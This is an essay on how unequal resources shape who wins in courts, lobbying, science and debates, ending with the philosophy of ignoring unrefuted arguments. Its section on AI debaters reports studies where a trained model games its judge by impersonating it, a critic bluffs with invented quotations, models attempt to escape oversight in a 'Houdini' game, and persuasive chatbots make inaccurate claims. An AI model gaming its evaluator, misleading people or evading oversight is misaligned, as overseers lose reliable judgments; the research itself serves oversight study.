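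The argument assumes that both sides can obtain the decisive study. If each has only a very limited choice of studies, competition may reduce what the judge learns. A version of the result still holds if each side has one kind of study and can repeat it as often as it likes, but a poor litigant can't do that.

Even when both sides have the same evidence, they can compete over what it means. In Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz (2016), *Adversarial decision-making*, each party offers an interpretation, and the court picks the one that seems to fit the evidence better. If the court never misjudges the fit, both parties have to offer the best interpretation. If it makes mistakes, each party exaggerates, because an exaggerated account sometimes wins and then brings a more favourable verdict. On average, verdicts then lean towards the party with the more extreme and less likely account. This bias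 disappears as the court gets better at judging fit or as the evidence grows.

### Repeat players in court

The best-known account of who wins in practice is Marc Galanter's *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974). It divides litigants into "one-shotters", who rarely go to court, and "repeat players", who handle many similar cases. An injured motorist is usually a one-shotter, and the insurance company is a repeat player. The insurer knows the procedure, employs specialists and can accept losing a single case. It can also settle claims that might set a bad precedent and fight those that might set a good one.

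Later studies mostly found the pattern he predicted. According to *Reexamining Litigant Success in State Supreme Courts* (Farole 1999), governments have generally done better in litigation than businesses, and businesses better than individuals. The advantage varies a good deal in size. Stanton Wheeler and colleagues (1987) studied nearly 6,000 decisions by 16 American state supreme courts between 1870 and 1970, and found that stronger parties had an advantage of only about five percentage points. Because appeal courts usually uphold the earlier decision, they compared how often a party won its own appeals with how often its opponents won theirs. Stacia Haynie (1994) found that weaker parties did better than stronger ones in the Philippine Supreme Court.

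Governments' success in court is weak evidence about the effect of money, because governments write many of the laws that courts apply and judges often defer to them. Even a poor government might win most of its cases.

A bigger problem is that most disputes never reach a verdict. Suppose an insurer receives 100 claims, of which 60 are valid. It pays 55 of the valid claims and fights the other 45. If the court decides every case correctly, the insurer wins 40 out of 45, or 89 percent. Somebody who saw only the verdicts might think the court favoured insurers.

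Settlements can also hide the richer side's advantage. George Priest and Benjamin Klein argued in 1984 that if both sides have equal stakes and can predict the result fairly well, they will settle the clear cases and go to trial over the close ones. Each side would then win about half of the trials, however many of the original claims were valid. A claimant who is owed £10,000 by an insurer but can't afford two years of litigation may accept £3,000. The insurer saves £7,000 because it could afford to wait, but trial win rates don't reflect this because the case was settled.

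Experiments avoid the selection problem by assigning resources at random. Carroll Seron and colleagues (2001) compared poor tenants in New York's housing court who were randomly offered lawyers with others who were not. Courts entered final judgments against 22 percent of the tenants with lawyers and 51 percent of those without. In a Massachusetts experiment by James Greiner and colleagues (2013), about two-thirds of occupants facing eviction kept their homes when offered full representation, compared with about one-third of those who got only limited help. Michael Cassidy and Janet Currie (2023) studied the gradual introduction of free lawyers across New York's ZIP codes and found that tenants who gained lawyers faced fewer eviction warrants and smaller money judgments.

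If each New York case had one correct outcome, random selection should have given both groups about the same share of tenants who deserved to lose. Their results differ by 29 percentage points, so the courts' error rates for the two groups must add up to at least 29 points. But the experiment can't show whether landlords had been winning cases they should have lost or lawyers were helping tenants to win such cases.

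A lawyer doesn't always make a difference. In another experiment, Greiner and Cassandra Pattanayak (2012) found that an offer of representation from Harvard law students had no significant effect on whether people won their appeals for unemployment benefit. One possible reason is that the judges in those hearings question the witnesses themselves. Posner thinks juries magnify differences between lawyers, because a judge who fears influencing the jury can't easily help the weaker side by asking questions.

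An active judge has drawbacks too. Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, compared a system in which the parties gather the evidence with one in which an investigator does. The investigator is impartial but knows less than the parties, and neither system was better in every case.

To learn how often the wrong side wins, researchers need to judge each case independently of its verdict. David Studdert and colleagues (2006) had doctors review 1,452 closed malpractice claims against American doctors and hospitals. Patients received money in 73 percent of the claims where the reviewers found that an error had caused an injury, and in 28 percent of those where they found an injury but no error. A payment is therefore fairly weak evidence of an error, with a likelihood ratio of about 2.6.

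Going by the reviewers' judgment, the wrong side won in more than a quarter of each kind of claim. Patients won only 21 percent of trial verdicts, but that figure overstates the insurers' advantage, because insurers had already paid many of the stronger claims. Patients received money in 61 percent of the cases resolved out of court. The study didn't compare the two sides' spending, so we can't tell from it how many of the wrong outcomes were due to money.

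### Small effects and large stakes in lobbying

Lempert (1999) argues in *A Classic at 25* that success in court has relatively little to do with why the "haves" do well in social life. A company that can get a law changed has less need to win lawsuits under the old one.

Karam Kang (2016) estimated how much lobbying changes a bill's chance of becoming law, using the American energy industry's lobbying spending and all the federal energy bills of 2007 and 2008. Her model accounts for spending by companies on both sides of a bill. The effect was statistically significant but very small. Lobbying still had an average return of over 130 percent, because the policies were worth so much to the companies.

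An example with invented numbers shows how both can be true. If a law is worth $460 million to a company, and $1 million of lobbying raises its chance of passing by half a percentage point, the company gains $2.3 million on average. That is a return of 130 percent after subtracting the cost. Yet the lobbying would change the outcome for only one in 200 such laws.

Kang's results don't show whether the companies were right about the policies or whether they changed anybody's mind. Lobbyists can offer things other than arguments. Langtry (2024), in *Inside the West Wing*, applies Tullock's function to contests between a government and interest groups. He counts giving legislators well-paid second jobs and moving factories to their districts as lobbying. His main example is a deal in which the Obama administration dropped a plan to allow imports of cheaper medicines, and the drug industry paid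 for advertising supporting the healthcare bill. A contest function may describe such a fight well even if the winner persuaded nobody.

### Misleading policymakers with real data

In science, a rich company can mislead people without faking results. James Weatherall, Cailin O'Connor and Justin Bruner modelled how this works in *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2020), drawing on the history of the tobacco industry.

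In their model, scientists choose between an established option that works half the time and a new one that works more often. Those who think the new option may be better keep testing it and share their results with colleagues. Everybody updates by Bayes' rule. Policymakers run no tests, but hear from some of the scientists and from a propagandist who wants them to stay with the old option. In the tobacco case, the old option would be to take no action against smoking. The propagandist can run real studies of the new option and publish only those in which it did badly. Scientists may then correctly conclude that the new option is better while policymakers become confident that it is worse.

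The propagandist does best by splitting its budget into many small studies. Suppose the new option works for 60 percent of people. It will look worse than the old one in only 1.7 percent of studies of 100 people (fewer than 50 successes), but in 17 percent of studies of ten people (fewer than five successes). A company that can pay for 100 participants therefore has a 1.7 percent chance of getting an unfavorable result to publish if it runs one large study, and an 84 percent chance of getting at least one if it runs ten small ones.

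We can also calculate the cost of cancelling the honest evidence. Suppose the policymakers consider only two possibilities, that the new option works for 60 percent of people or for 40 percent. Then only the number of reported successes minus the number of reported failures matters to them. If the true figure is 60 percent, honest scientists who test ten people add 2 to this difference on average. A company that tests ten people and publishes only bad results subtracts an average of 0.47, counting the studies it throws away as zero. It needs about 4.3 times the scientists' budget to cancel their work. With studies of 100 people, it would need about 256 times their budget.

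If policymakers accept reports about single people, the company can publish every failure and hide every success. It then subtracts 0.4 per person tested, while the honest scientists add only 0.2, so it can win with little more than half their budget. The advantage the scientists get from being right therefore depends heavily on the smallest study policymakers will accept.

The propagandist may not need to run any studies. Tobacco companies also publicised work by independent scientists that suited them, which Weatherall and colleagues call selective sharing. Suppose independent scientists run 100 honest studies of ten people each. A policymaker reads five, which add 10 to the total on average. The company reads the other 95 and sends the policymaker those in which the new option did badly. There will be about 16, which together subtract about 45. The company pays only for reading and postage.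 If each study had covered 100 people, the five would have added 100 and the company's selection would have subtracted only about 7.

Like Skaperdas and Vaidya's judge, these policymakers take evidence at face value. They would do better if they knew how many studies the company had run. In 100 studies of ten people each, about 17 should make the new option look worse if it works for 60 percent of people, and about 63 should if it works for 40 percent. A policymaker who knows that the company ran 100 studies and sees it publish 17 of them should conclude that the new option works. Policymakers who ignored all industry-funded research could not use the company's own data against it in this way.

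Selective publication happens. Erick Turner and colleagues (2008) compared 74 antidepressant trials registered with the FDA, the American drug regulator, with what medical journals published about them. The FDA considered 38 of the trials positive, and journals published 37 of those. Of the other 36 trials, 22 were never published, and 11 were published in a form that Turner and colleagues thought made them look positive. As a result, 94 percent of the published trials seemed positive, while the FDA considered only about half of all the trials positive. The drugs did beat a placebo when Turner and colleagues combined all the data, so in this case selective publication had exaggerated a true claim.

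The tobacco industry used its resources to support the false claim that passive smoking is harmless. Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero (1998) examined 106 review articles on the health effects of passive smoking and found that 39 concluded it was not harmful. Authors with ties to the tobacco industry wrote 29 of those 39. The industry could repeatedly get this claim into the literature, though the count doesn't measure how many policymakers believed it.

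## What do experiments with AI debaters show about unequal ability?

Studies of courts rarely show how often the richer side wins when it is wrong, because researchers seldom know who deserved to win. Experiments with AI debaters can avoid this problem because researchers can choose questions with known answers, assign a model to argue each side, and count how often the judge picks the right answer. They can also choose how capable the debaters and the judge are.

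Ability can be unequal in three ways. Both debaters may know more than the judge, as when two engineers argue about the bridge in front of the council's chair. One debater may be stronger than the other. Or a persuader may have no opponent, as when Ana's company sends a chatbot to talk to each councillor privately. Researchers have often tested judges who know less than the debaters, and have tested lone persuaders on tens of thousands of people, but they have rarely made one debater stronger than the other.

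### Debaters who know more than the judge

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) gave two copies of a language model a science-fiction story and had them argue for different answers to a question about it. The judge had not read the story and saw only the arguments, with quotations that a program had checked against the text. Human judges chose the right answer 88 percent of the time and AI judges 76 percent. When the judge heard a single advocate, who defended the wrong answer half the time, human judges were right 78 percent of the time and AI judges 54 percent.

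Much of this benefit may have come from the quotations, which gave the judge evidence that only the debaters could otherwise see. Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested debate on mathematics, coding and logic problems that the judge could see in full, and found weaker effects or none.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when debate helps a judge weaker than the debaters. In their experiments, a strong model solves a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and defends its solution. A second copy of the same model acts as a critic and says whether it agrees and why. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is correct. For comparison, the judge also hears the solver without a critic.

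The judges' score was macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct solutions and recognising wrong ones, so a judge that accepts everything scores badly. The experiments covered five pairs of models. Adding the critic raised the score by 14 and 16 points for the two pairs that worked on puzzles. It raised the score of one programming pair by 14 points, or by 7 with simpler instructions to the judge. The other two programming pairs showed no significant change.

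In the three pairs that improved, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones. In the other two, they were about equally good, so the judge had little to learn from the critic. Those two judges also did less checking of their own when a critic took part. Among the correct verdicts that Elasky and colleagues reviewed, one of these judges had worked through the problem itself in 82 percent when it heard only the solver, but in 31 percent when it also heard a critic. With a critic, it tended to summarise the critic's opinion without testing it. Because the critic's lack of advantage and the judge's reduced checking occurred in the same two pairs, the experiment can't show which matters more.

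Further argument did not help the judges. In the three successful pairs, judges who saw only the opening statements reached the same verdict as judges who also saw the rebuttals in 94 to 99 percent of cases. On the programming problems, an independent critic helped the judge, and adding a second solver to argue for its own solution did not make up for the lack of one. But the critic in these experiments was free to agree with the solver, so the results don't show how judges would cope with an opponent trying to mislead them.

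Carro and colleagues assigned one debater to argue the false side and recruited 507 people as judges. The debates were about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the usual biological molecules). Both debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and each had three turns of up to 100 words. About half of the judges started with a false belief about the topic.

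Reading a debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. Hearing a single advocate made no significant difference, with accuracy going from 51.3 to 48.8 percent. The 507 participants were split across five experiments, so the main result comes from only about 90 of them. Those judges also started below the 50 percent expected from guessing. Some of their improvement could be luck, since guessers who happened to score 41 percent would tend to score closer to 50 if they guessed again.

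Carro and colleagues found that voting helped. When they combined people's answers into group votes weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8 percent before the debate to 65.3 percent after it. Letting the judges discuss the debate with each other added nothing.

The AI judges had mixed results. Without any planted beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8 to 90.4 percent after reading the debates. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, though that drop could be chance. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent.

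An AI judge may also prefer the way other models write. De Wynter and Yuan (2025), in *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*, had people and models pick the winners of 51 debates in which the second debater was always an AI. The models chose the second debater 62 percent of the time on average, and the people did so 37 percent of the time. The sample is small and the models are now old, but such a preference would favour whichever side used AI to write its arguments.

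### Training a model to win

The judge's errors matter more when developers use its verdicts to train a model, because training then rewards whatever convinces the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on competition mathematics, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. They used the correct answers only to measure the results.

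When the judge saw only the solution, the model soon learned to fool it. The judge approved more and more solutions while fewer of them were correct. By 30 percent of the way through training, about 90 percent of the solutions included text in which the model impersonated the judge or another participant.

In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. The judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent without the critic. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3 percent, so debate closed about 45 percent of the gap. It is more useful that accuracy stayed near its peak, because a developer who has no answer key can't tell when accuracy starts to fall or when to stop training.

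This worked only with a limit on the length of the critic's objections. In early runs without a limit, the critic won almost every debate by writing longer and longer objections, although the solver was probably right more than half the time. Limits of between 50 and 150 words prevented this, but Kenton and colleagues point out that 150 words may be too few to explain a subtle error. They think debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless the rules prevent it.

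They then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and restricting its answers to fewer than 50 words. The critic now mostly bluffed, inventing quotations from the solution and falsely saying that the solver had misread the question. Letting the solver reply brought accuracy nearly back to the level reached with the stronger judge. Rebuttals made no difference to the judges in Elasky and colleagues' experiments, so they may be worth the time mainly when a judge can't check for itself.

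An earlier experiment also found that training against an opponent matters. Arnesen, Rein and Michael reported in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) that judges became more accurate as models learned to win debates. They found no such improvement when a model learned to persuade the judge without an opponent. Khan and colleagues had found that judges became less accurate as lone advocates became more persuasive. They made the advocates more persuasive without training, by having a model generate several arguments and keep the most convincing.

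### When one debater is stronger

Khan and colleagues also ran a tournament between 20 debaters of different strengths. They built these from four language models, and rated them with the Elo system used in chess. Each debater got one rating for defending correct answers and another for defending incorrect ones. If the honest side's rating is H and the dishonest side's is D, then:

honest side's chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^((D − H)/400))

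This is Tullock's contest function in another form, with 10^(rating/400) in place of each side's spending. Suppose, for illustration, that being right is worth 100 rating points. The honest side then wins 64 percent of the time against an equally skilled opponent. It wins half the time if the dishonest side is 100 points more skilled, and 24 percent of the time if the dishonest side is 300 points more skilled.

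In the tournament, models got higher ratings when they defended correct answers, and the difference was larger for more persuasive models. So if both sides improve together, the judge should be right more often. But a weak honest debater gains less from being right, so this advantage does little to help it against a strong dishonest one. When human judges in the same study got an answer wrong after a debate, the most common reason was that the honest debater had made weak arguments, usually by choosing poor quotations. All the debaters had the same word limit, so the ratings measure differences in skill rather than in the amount of text.

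Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, also paired models of unequal strength. In four games, including a debate, a "Guard" tried to stop a usually more capable "Houdini" from escaping oversight. Every model played both roles and received a separate Elo rating for each. Under the Elo formula, a Guard rated 400 points below its opponent is expected to win only one game in 11. For a given gap in ability, weaker Guards won more often in the debate game than in the other three, but in all four they won less often as Houdini became stronger.

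A 2026 experiment by the research group Arcadia Alignment came closest to giving each side its own budget. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each of 28 problems in programming, logic and formal mathematics, and 50 critiques of each solution. A weaker model, acting as judge, scored them all. This let the researchers work out what would happen if, for example, the solver submitted whichever of ten attempts the judge scored highest, while the critic had only one attempt.

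Extra attempts can help a solver find either a correct solution or a wrong one that the judge accepts. On the programming problems, when the judge saw no critique, extra attempts made the solver win more often but submit correct solutions less often. Adding a critic with a single attempt removed this effect. Letting the critic pick the best of ten critiques made no clear difference to how often the solver was right on any of the three kinds of problem.

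This suggests that having a critic at all matters more than giving the critic a larger budget. But the estimates were too noisy to rule out a modest benefit from a larger budget, and the solver may not have had enough attempts to get past the weaker critic. The critic also could not think privately before speaking, and it often announced several flaws, withdrew each one, and only then found a real mistake. By then the judge no longer trusted it, so an honest critic can lose even after finding a real mistake.

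Few researchers have varied the two debaters' budgets separately. None of these experiments gave a dishonest debater ten times as many words or ten times as much computing power as an honest one and then measured how often the judge got the answer right. We therefore can't yet quantify the bounded defensibility of a true answer in a debate between AI systems.

Contests between AI and human debaters don't fill this gap, because they measure skill. In *This House Debates AI*, Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) entered Llama 3.1 405B, a language model from 2024, in 100 Oxford-style debates against 20 experienced human debaters. Five people rated each debate without knowing who the debaters were. The model won 51.2 percent of the time and came sixth out of 21 on average score. It generally beat the humans on presentation, including clarity and confidence, but only matched them on evidence,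 originality and how convincing it was. The raters' own opinions tended to move towards whichever side they thought had won. So if a polished style helps a debater win, it may also change what the audience believes.

### Persuaders with no opponent

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults chat about a political issue with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of a position the researchers had chosen. Participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with people who had not had a persuasive conversation.

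They tried eight strategies, including storytelling and appeals to the person's moral values. Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points when it was told only to be as persuasive as it could. Across the strategies, each additional factual claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

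The models' accuracy fell as they made more claims. When one version of GPT-4o focused on facts, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent when it used other strategies. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinions by 15.9 points. It made about 22 claims per conversation, nearly 30 percent of them inaccurate. The average conversation in the experiments had fewer than six claims, with 16 percent inaccurate.

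The false claims do not seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told a model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. Across all the conditions, they found no sign that false claims persuaded better than true ones once they accounted for the total number of claims. An honest persuader can therefore do just as well with the same number of true claims, though a dishonest one may still have an advantage if the honest one runs out of relevant facts first.

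Computing power was a surprisingly weak advantage. The researchers estimated that training a model with ten times as much computing power would add only 1.6 points of persuasion. Two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had refined them differently after the initial training. The researchers also made a small open model about as persuasive as one of these versions. They generated at least 12 possible replies at each turn and used the one that another model predicted would be most convincing, a method that a group with little money could also use.

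Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with 56 elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. They let the debaters choose the issues, paid them to prepare and offered bonuses of up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, and AI moved them 4.6 points further. In a second study, 43 of the debaters returned after about eight hours of practice against the AI, during which they could see what it would have written in their place. They still trailed it by 4.1 points.

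The researchers also made the AI match the debaters' speed and reply length. It normally replied in less than a second with about 294 words, but now it took about a minute and a half and wrote around 55. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points and a margin of error of less than two points either way. It also made fewer factual claims per conversation, about 12 instead of 37.

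People were randomly assigned to the slower AI, so this is strong evidence that the speed and length of the AI's replies caused its advantage. The evidence that the number of claims was responsible is weaker, because the restrictions also made people enjoy the conversation less and feel less understood. But across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasiveness, and the number of accurate claims accounted for 75 percent.

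Each extra claim probably adds less than the one before. At the earlier rate of 0.3 points per claim, 25 more claims would have added 7.5 points, but the unrestricted AI was only 4.2 points more persuasive than the slower one. Hackenburg and colleagues can't say why the number of claims matters. Each claim may persuade people a little, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that appeals to a particular person. People may also treat a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case, as the uninvolved readers did in Petty and Cacioppo's experiment.

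Volume beat skill in these conversations, but this doesn't show that volume beats truth, because the political positions had no agreed right answer and nobody pointed out which claims were false. Participants were poor at spotting false claims on their own. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether participants felt that the persuader had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match). An opponent could have helped just by identifying some of the false claims, as the critics did for the judges of programming problems.

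Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on people who answered a follow-up survey had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had shrunk from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. A single conversation may therefore matter little in the long run. A company or government that can afford to talk to everybody every month might keep the effect going, but nobody has tested that yet.

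A warning can partly substitute for an opponent. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment covering 60 policy issues in which a chatbot was less persuasive when people knew that its purpose was to persuade them. The estimated effect was in this direction on every issue. Warned participants came up with more counterarguments and didn't leave the conversation any sooner. By contrast, Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. Learning what a speaker wants from them seems to make people more careful than learning only that it is a machine.

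## Is it ever rational to ignore an argument one cannot refute?

In 1967 the British statistician I. J. Good proved that a coherent decision-maker always prefers collecting free evidence to ignoring it (Torsell, 2024, *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*). People who know that a chatbot wants to persuade them would therefore be making a mistake if they closed the window, provided that listening was free and they were sure to weigh what they heard correctly. Frank Ramsey had anticipated the result in an unpublished note, and Janina Hosiasson published another forerunner of the argument in 1931.

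Suppose letting the bus cross gains the town £10,000 if the bridge is safe and costs the town £30,000 if it isn't. The chair is 70 percent sure the bridge is safe. Letting the bus cross would lose £2,000 on average, so the chair refuses. An engineer then offers a free test that 90 percent of safe bridges pass, along with 20 percent of unsafe ones. If the chair allows the bus only after a pass, the town gains £4,500 on average (63 percent of £10,000 minus 6 percent of £30,000).

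Good's proof generalises this. After each possible result, the chair picks whichever option then looks best. Doing what the chair would have done without the test is always one of the options, so:

average over results of (best expected value given the result) ≥ best expected value without the test

The two sides are equal if no result would change the decision. In this example, the chair should allow the bus when more than 75 percent sure that the bridge is safe. A pass multiplies the odds by 4.5 and a fail divides them by 8. A chair who starts out less than 40 percent sure or more than 96 percent sure would therefore make the same decision whatever the result. For such a chair, the test does no harm if it takes no time, but the chair should skip it if it takes up half the meeting.

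The least controversial reason to ignore an argument is that examining it may take more resources than the chance of a better decision is worth. The chair can work this out without knowing what is wrong with the argument.

### When free evidence does harm

Good also assumed that people are certain they will respond correctly to what they learn. In *Rational Aversion to Information*, Neth drops this assumption and finds that rationality can then require refusing free, relevant information. Suppose Ana speaks so well that the chair would let the bus cross after hearing her, whether or not the bridge is safe. Listening to her would cost the town £2,000 on average, while staying out of the room would cost nothing. A chair who could hear her out and stay at 70 percent would also avoid the loss, but not everybody can count on doing that.

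The theorem also assumes that people have exact probabilities. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that it doesn't generally hold for people with less precise beliefs, such as a chair who can only say that the bridge is between 40 and 80 percent likely to be safe.

*The Value of Biased Information* (Das, 2023) describes a stranger case, in which someone follows the standard rule for updating beliefs and still does better not to look. A visitor is 99 percent sure that a wall is red, and thinks there is a 1 percent chance that it is white with a red light shining on it. It will look red either way. Some philosophers hold that when we look at a red wall, our evidence is that it is red, not just that it looks red. If the visitor would treat "the wall is red" as evidence even when the wall is white, looking is certain to raise the visitor's confidence to 100 percent.

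Before looking, the visitor should prefer a certain 99.5p to a bet that pays £1 if the wall is red, because the bet is worth only 99p. The visitor will prefer the bet after looking, so looking costs half a penny on average by the visitor's estimate before looking.

One might object that the visitor learns only that the wall looks red, which was certain anyway and should change nothing. Das gives a second case in which the visitor's evidence is always true. The visitor is 99 percent sure that the wall is red and made of sandalwood. There is a 0.5 percent chance that a red light will fool the visitor's eyes and a 0.5 percent chance that perfume will fool the visitor's nose, but never both. If neither happens, the visitor's confidence rises to 100 percent. If one sense is fooled, the other still supplies a true fact that rules out one of the two tricks, and confidence rises to about 99.5 percent.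 Confidence therefore rises in every case. This still depends on counting facts about the wall as evidence, which the objector may reject.

Das discusses inquiries in general, not partisan speakers, but the cases suggest a useful check. An ordinary Bayesian's confidence today must equal the confidence they expect, on average, to have tomorrow. If the chair can predict that meeting Ana's company will make the bridge seem safer, either the chair should already be more confident that it is safe or the chair is about to overreact.

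### Kripke's paradox

People also refuse to listen because they think they already know the answer. The philosopher Saul Kripke based a paradox on this in a 1972 lecture, and Gilbert Harman published a version a year later. Suppose the chair knows that the bridge is safe. Any evidence that it is unsafe must then be misleading, because it supports a false claim. People should disregard evidence they know is misleading, so the chair can disregard every future report of a crack.

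According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes*, most epistemologists accept Harman's reply that new evidence can change what a person knows. If the chair is 99 percent sure that the bridge is safe and then reads a report that is 50 times as likely if the bridge is unsafe, the chair's confidence should fall to 66 percent. The chair no longer knows that the bridge is safe, and so no longer knows that the report is misleading. The chair did know beforehand that any such report would be misleading, but this knowledge was useless because the chair lost it on reading the report.

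Kripke noticed that a quick-thinking dogmatist can get around this by throwing the engineer's letters away unopened. Bob Beddor (2019) uses Good's theorem to reply that if reading free evidence is always the rational thing to do, planning to avoid it is irrational. This reply works only if reading the letters is free.

Weak evidence is a problem for Harman's reply too. Suppose a report of a hairline crack is only twice as likely if the bridge is unsafe than if it is safe. One report lowers the chair's confidence that the bridge is safe from 99 to 98 percent. That may not be enough to destroy knowledge, so Harman's reply doesn't explain why the chair shouldn't ignore the report. But if the chair ignores five independent reports of this kind, the chair will still be 99 percent sure when the right figure is 76 percent, so anyone who sets weak arguments aside needs to keep count of them.

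Rachel Fraser (2022) worries about people who become more confident by throwing out evidence. When Robert Millikan and Harvey Fletcher measured the elementary electric charge using tiny droplets, they discounted some droplets whose results seemed too far off. This made the measurement more precise and helped Millikan win the 1923 Nobel Prize in Physics. When the physicist Gerald Holton read Millikan's notebooks in 1978, he was shocked by how many unfavourable results had never been published. A defender can compare the discarded droplets to pieces from another jigsaw, which are easy to recognise once the rest of the picture fits together. That may be fair, but agreement among droplets selected because they agree is weaker evidence than the same agreement among all the droplets.

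### Does it help to be an amateur?

The philosopher Jeremy Fantl accepts that people may sometimes disregard an argument simply because they know its conclusion is false. He made the case in his 2018 book *The Limitations of the Open Mind*, and Fantl (2024), in *Précis of The Limitations of the Open Mind*, sets it out in three steps:

1. People can know that a controversial claim is true even if they have spent time on an argument against it, find every step compelling and can't see what is wrong with it.
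2. People should do whatever the facts they know give them a decisive reason to do. Somebody who knows that a glass contains petrol shouldn't drink from it.
3. The fact that an argument is misleading is normally a decisive reason not to become more confident in its conclusion.

It follows that someone who knows Lee Harvey Oswald acted alone in killing President Kennedy shouldn't be open to changing their mind, even if they can't refute an argument that he acted under orders.

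Most of the dispute is about the first step, which is clearly true of some trick arguments. Few people can say what is wrong with Zeno's arguments that nothing moves, yet everybody still knows that things move. Fantl extends this to controversial claims by asking how surprising it is that a reader can't find a flaw. Amateurs often fail to find flaws in technical arguments, so another failure is weak evidence that the argument is sound.

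Suppose an amateur and a statistician are each 95 percent sure of a claim, and both read a statistical argument against it without finding a flaw. The amateur would find no flaw in 90 percent of sound arguments of this kind and 80 percent of misleading ones, so the likelihood ratio is 1.125 and the amateur's confidence should drop to about 94 percent. The statistician would also find no flaw in 90 percent of the sound ones, but in only 5 percent of the misleading ones, so the ratio is 18 and the statistician's confidence should drop to about 51 percent.

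It seems odd that ignorance should protect a belief from counterarguments. The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of *The Limitations of the Open Mind* argues that trust in experts better explains why someone can rationally reject an argument they can't refute. A reader who can't fault a logician's argument that some contradictions are true may still reject it because most other logicians do. It is much less clear that the reader would know the argument was wrong without knowing what other logicians thought.

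The same review points out that an amateur who is easily taken in by bad arguments about the climate may have reached their own view through one. Fantl answers that people can be amateurs about the evidence in the counterargument and competent with the evidence behind their own belief. But the evidence they understand may not be typical of the rest.

A novice may also watch an expert fail to refute an argument. If both start out knowing the same thing, neither can fault the new argument against it, and the expert stops believing it, it would be absurd for the novice to keep believing it as before. *Let Me Think About It More* (Ballantyne 2024) also questions whether amateurs keep their knowledge more easily than experts. In his reply, Fantl says that an amateur can reasonably presume that an expert would find the flaw, but he accepts that the amateur may lose that knowledge on learning that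 an expert has tried and failed. This concession brings him close to the reviewer's view that the amateur is really relying on experts.

Fantl's rule is also easy to abuse, because people who are wrong often think they know they are right. He replies that any true rule can mislead someone who is mistaken about the facts. For example, it is safe to pull the trigger of an empty gun, but someone who wrongly thinks a gun is empty can kill somebody by following that rule. He can defend the rule as true this way, but it is still less useful as advice, since people on both sides of a dispute will think it applies to them.

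Gregory Stoutenburg, reviewing *The Limitations of the Open Mind*, concludes that if people can know ordinary controversial claims, Fantl's principles strongly support closing one's mind to the other side. Readers who find that implausible should doubt that they have such knowledge. The choice looks less stark in terms of probabilities. The amateur who moves from 95 to 94 percent has barely changed their mind, and didn't need to settle whether 95 percent counts as knowledge. But even a change that small can matter, as in the example of the five hairline cracks.

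Fantl also argues that people often shouldn't discuss such arguments even with their minds made up. If they admit that nothing will change their minds, the discussion will probably achieve little, and if they hide this, they are being deceptive. McCormick (2024), in *Comments on Jeremy Fantl's The Limitations of the Open Mind*, thinks such conversations can be fruitful without that kind of deception. Fantl agrees that this is possible but thinks it is very hard.

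### Convinced by everybody

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, came to ignore some arguments after opposing ones had each convinced him. In the essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, he describes reading *Ages in Chaos*, a book of pseudohistory by Immanuel Velikovsky, and finding it obviously correct. He then found the rebuttals obviously correct, then the rebuttals to the rebuttals, and so on for several more rounds.

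Alexander stopped believing Velikovsky after reading other cranks. Several were nearly as persuasive, but their theories contradicted one another. Noah's Flood can't be a memory of both the fall of Atlantis and a change in the Earth's orbit. Alexander concluded that he was gullible about ancient history, and decided to accept what professors of archaeology say. If he now hears a new theory of the Bronze Age, he will agree that it makes sense but won't change his mind.

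He calls this the correct Bayesian response. If false arguments sound just as convincing as true ones, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the listener should keep their existing beliefs. His reading also suggests a way to test oneself. Someone who finds four incompatible theories convincing knows that at least three of them are false.

Alexander says he trusts his own reasoning in most cases, and ignores arguments he can't refute only when they are of a notoriously deceptive kind and in a field he knows little about. He also admits that if everybody did this, nobody would discover that a basic belief was wrong. The policy works for him partly because other people do examine the arguments.

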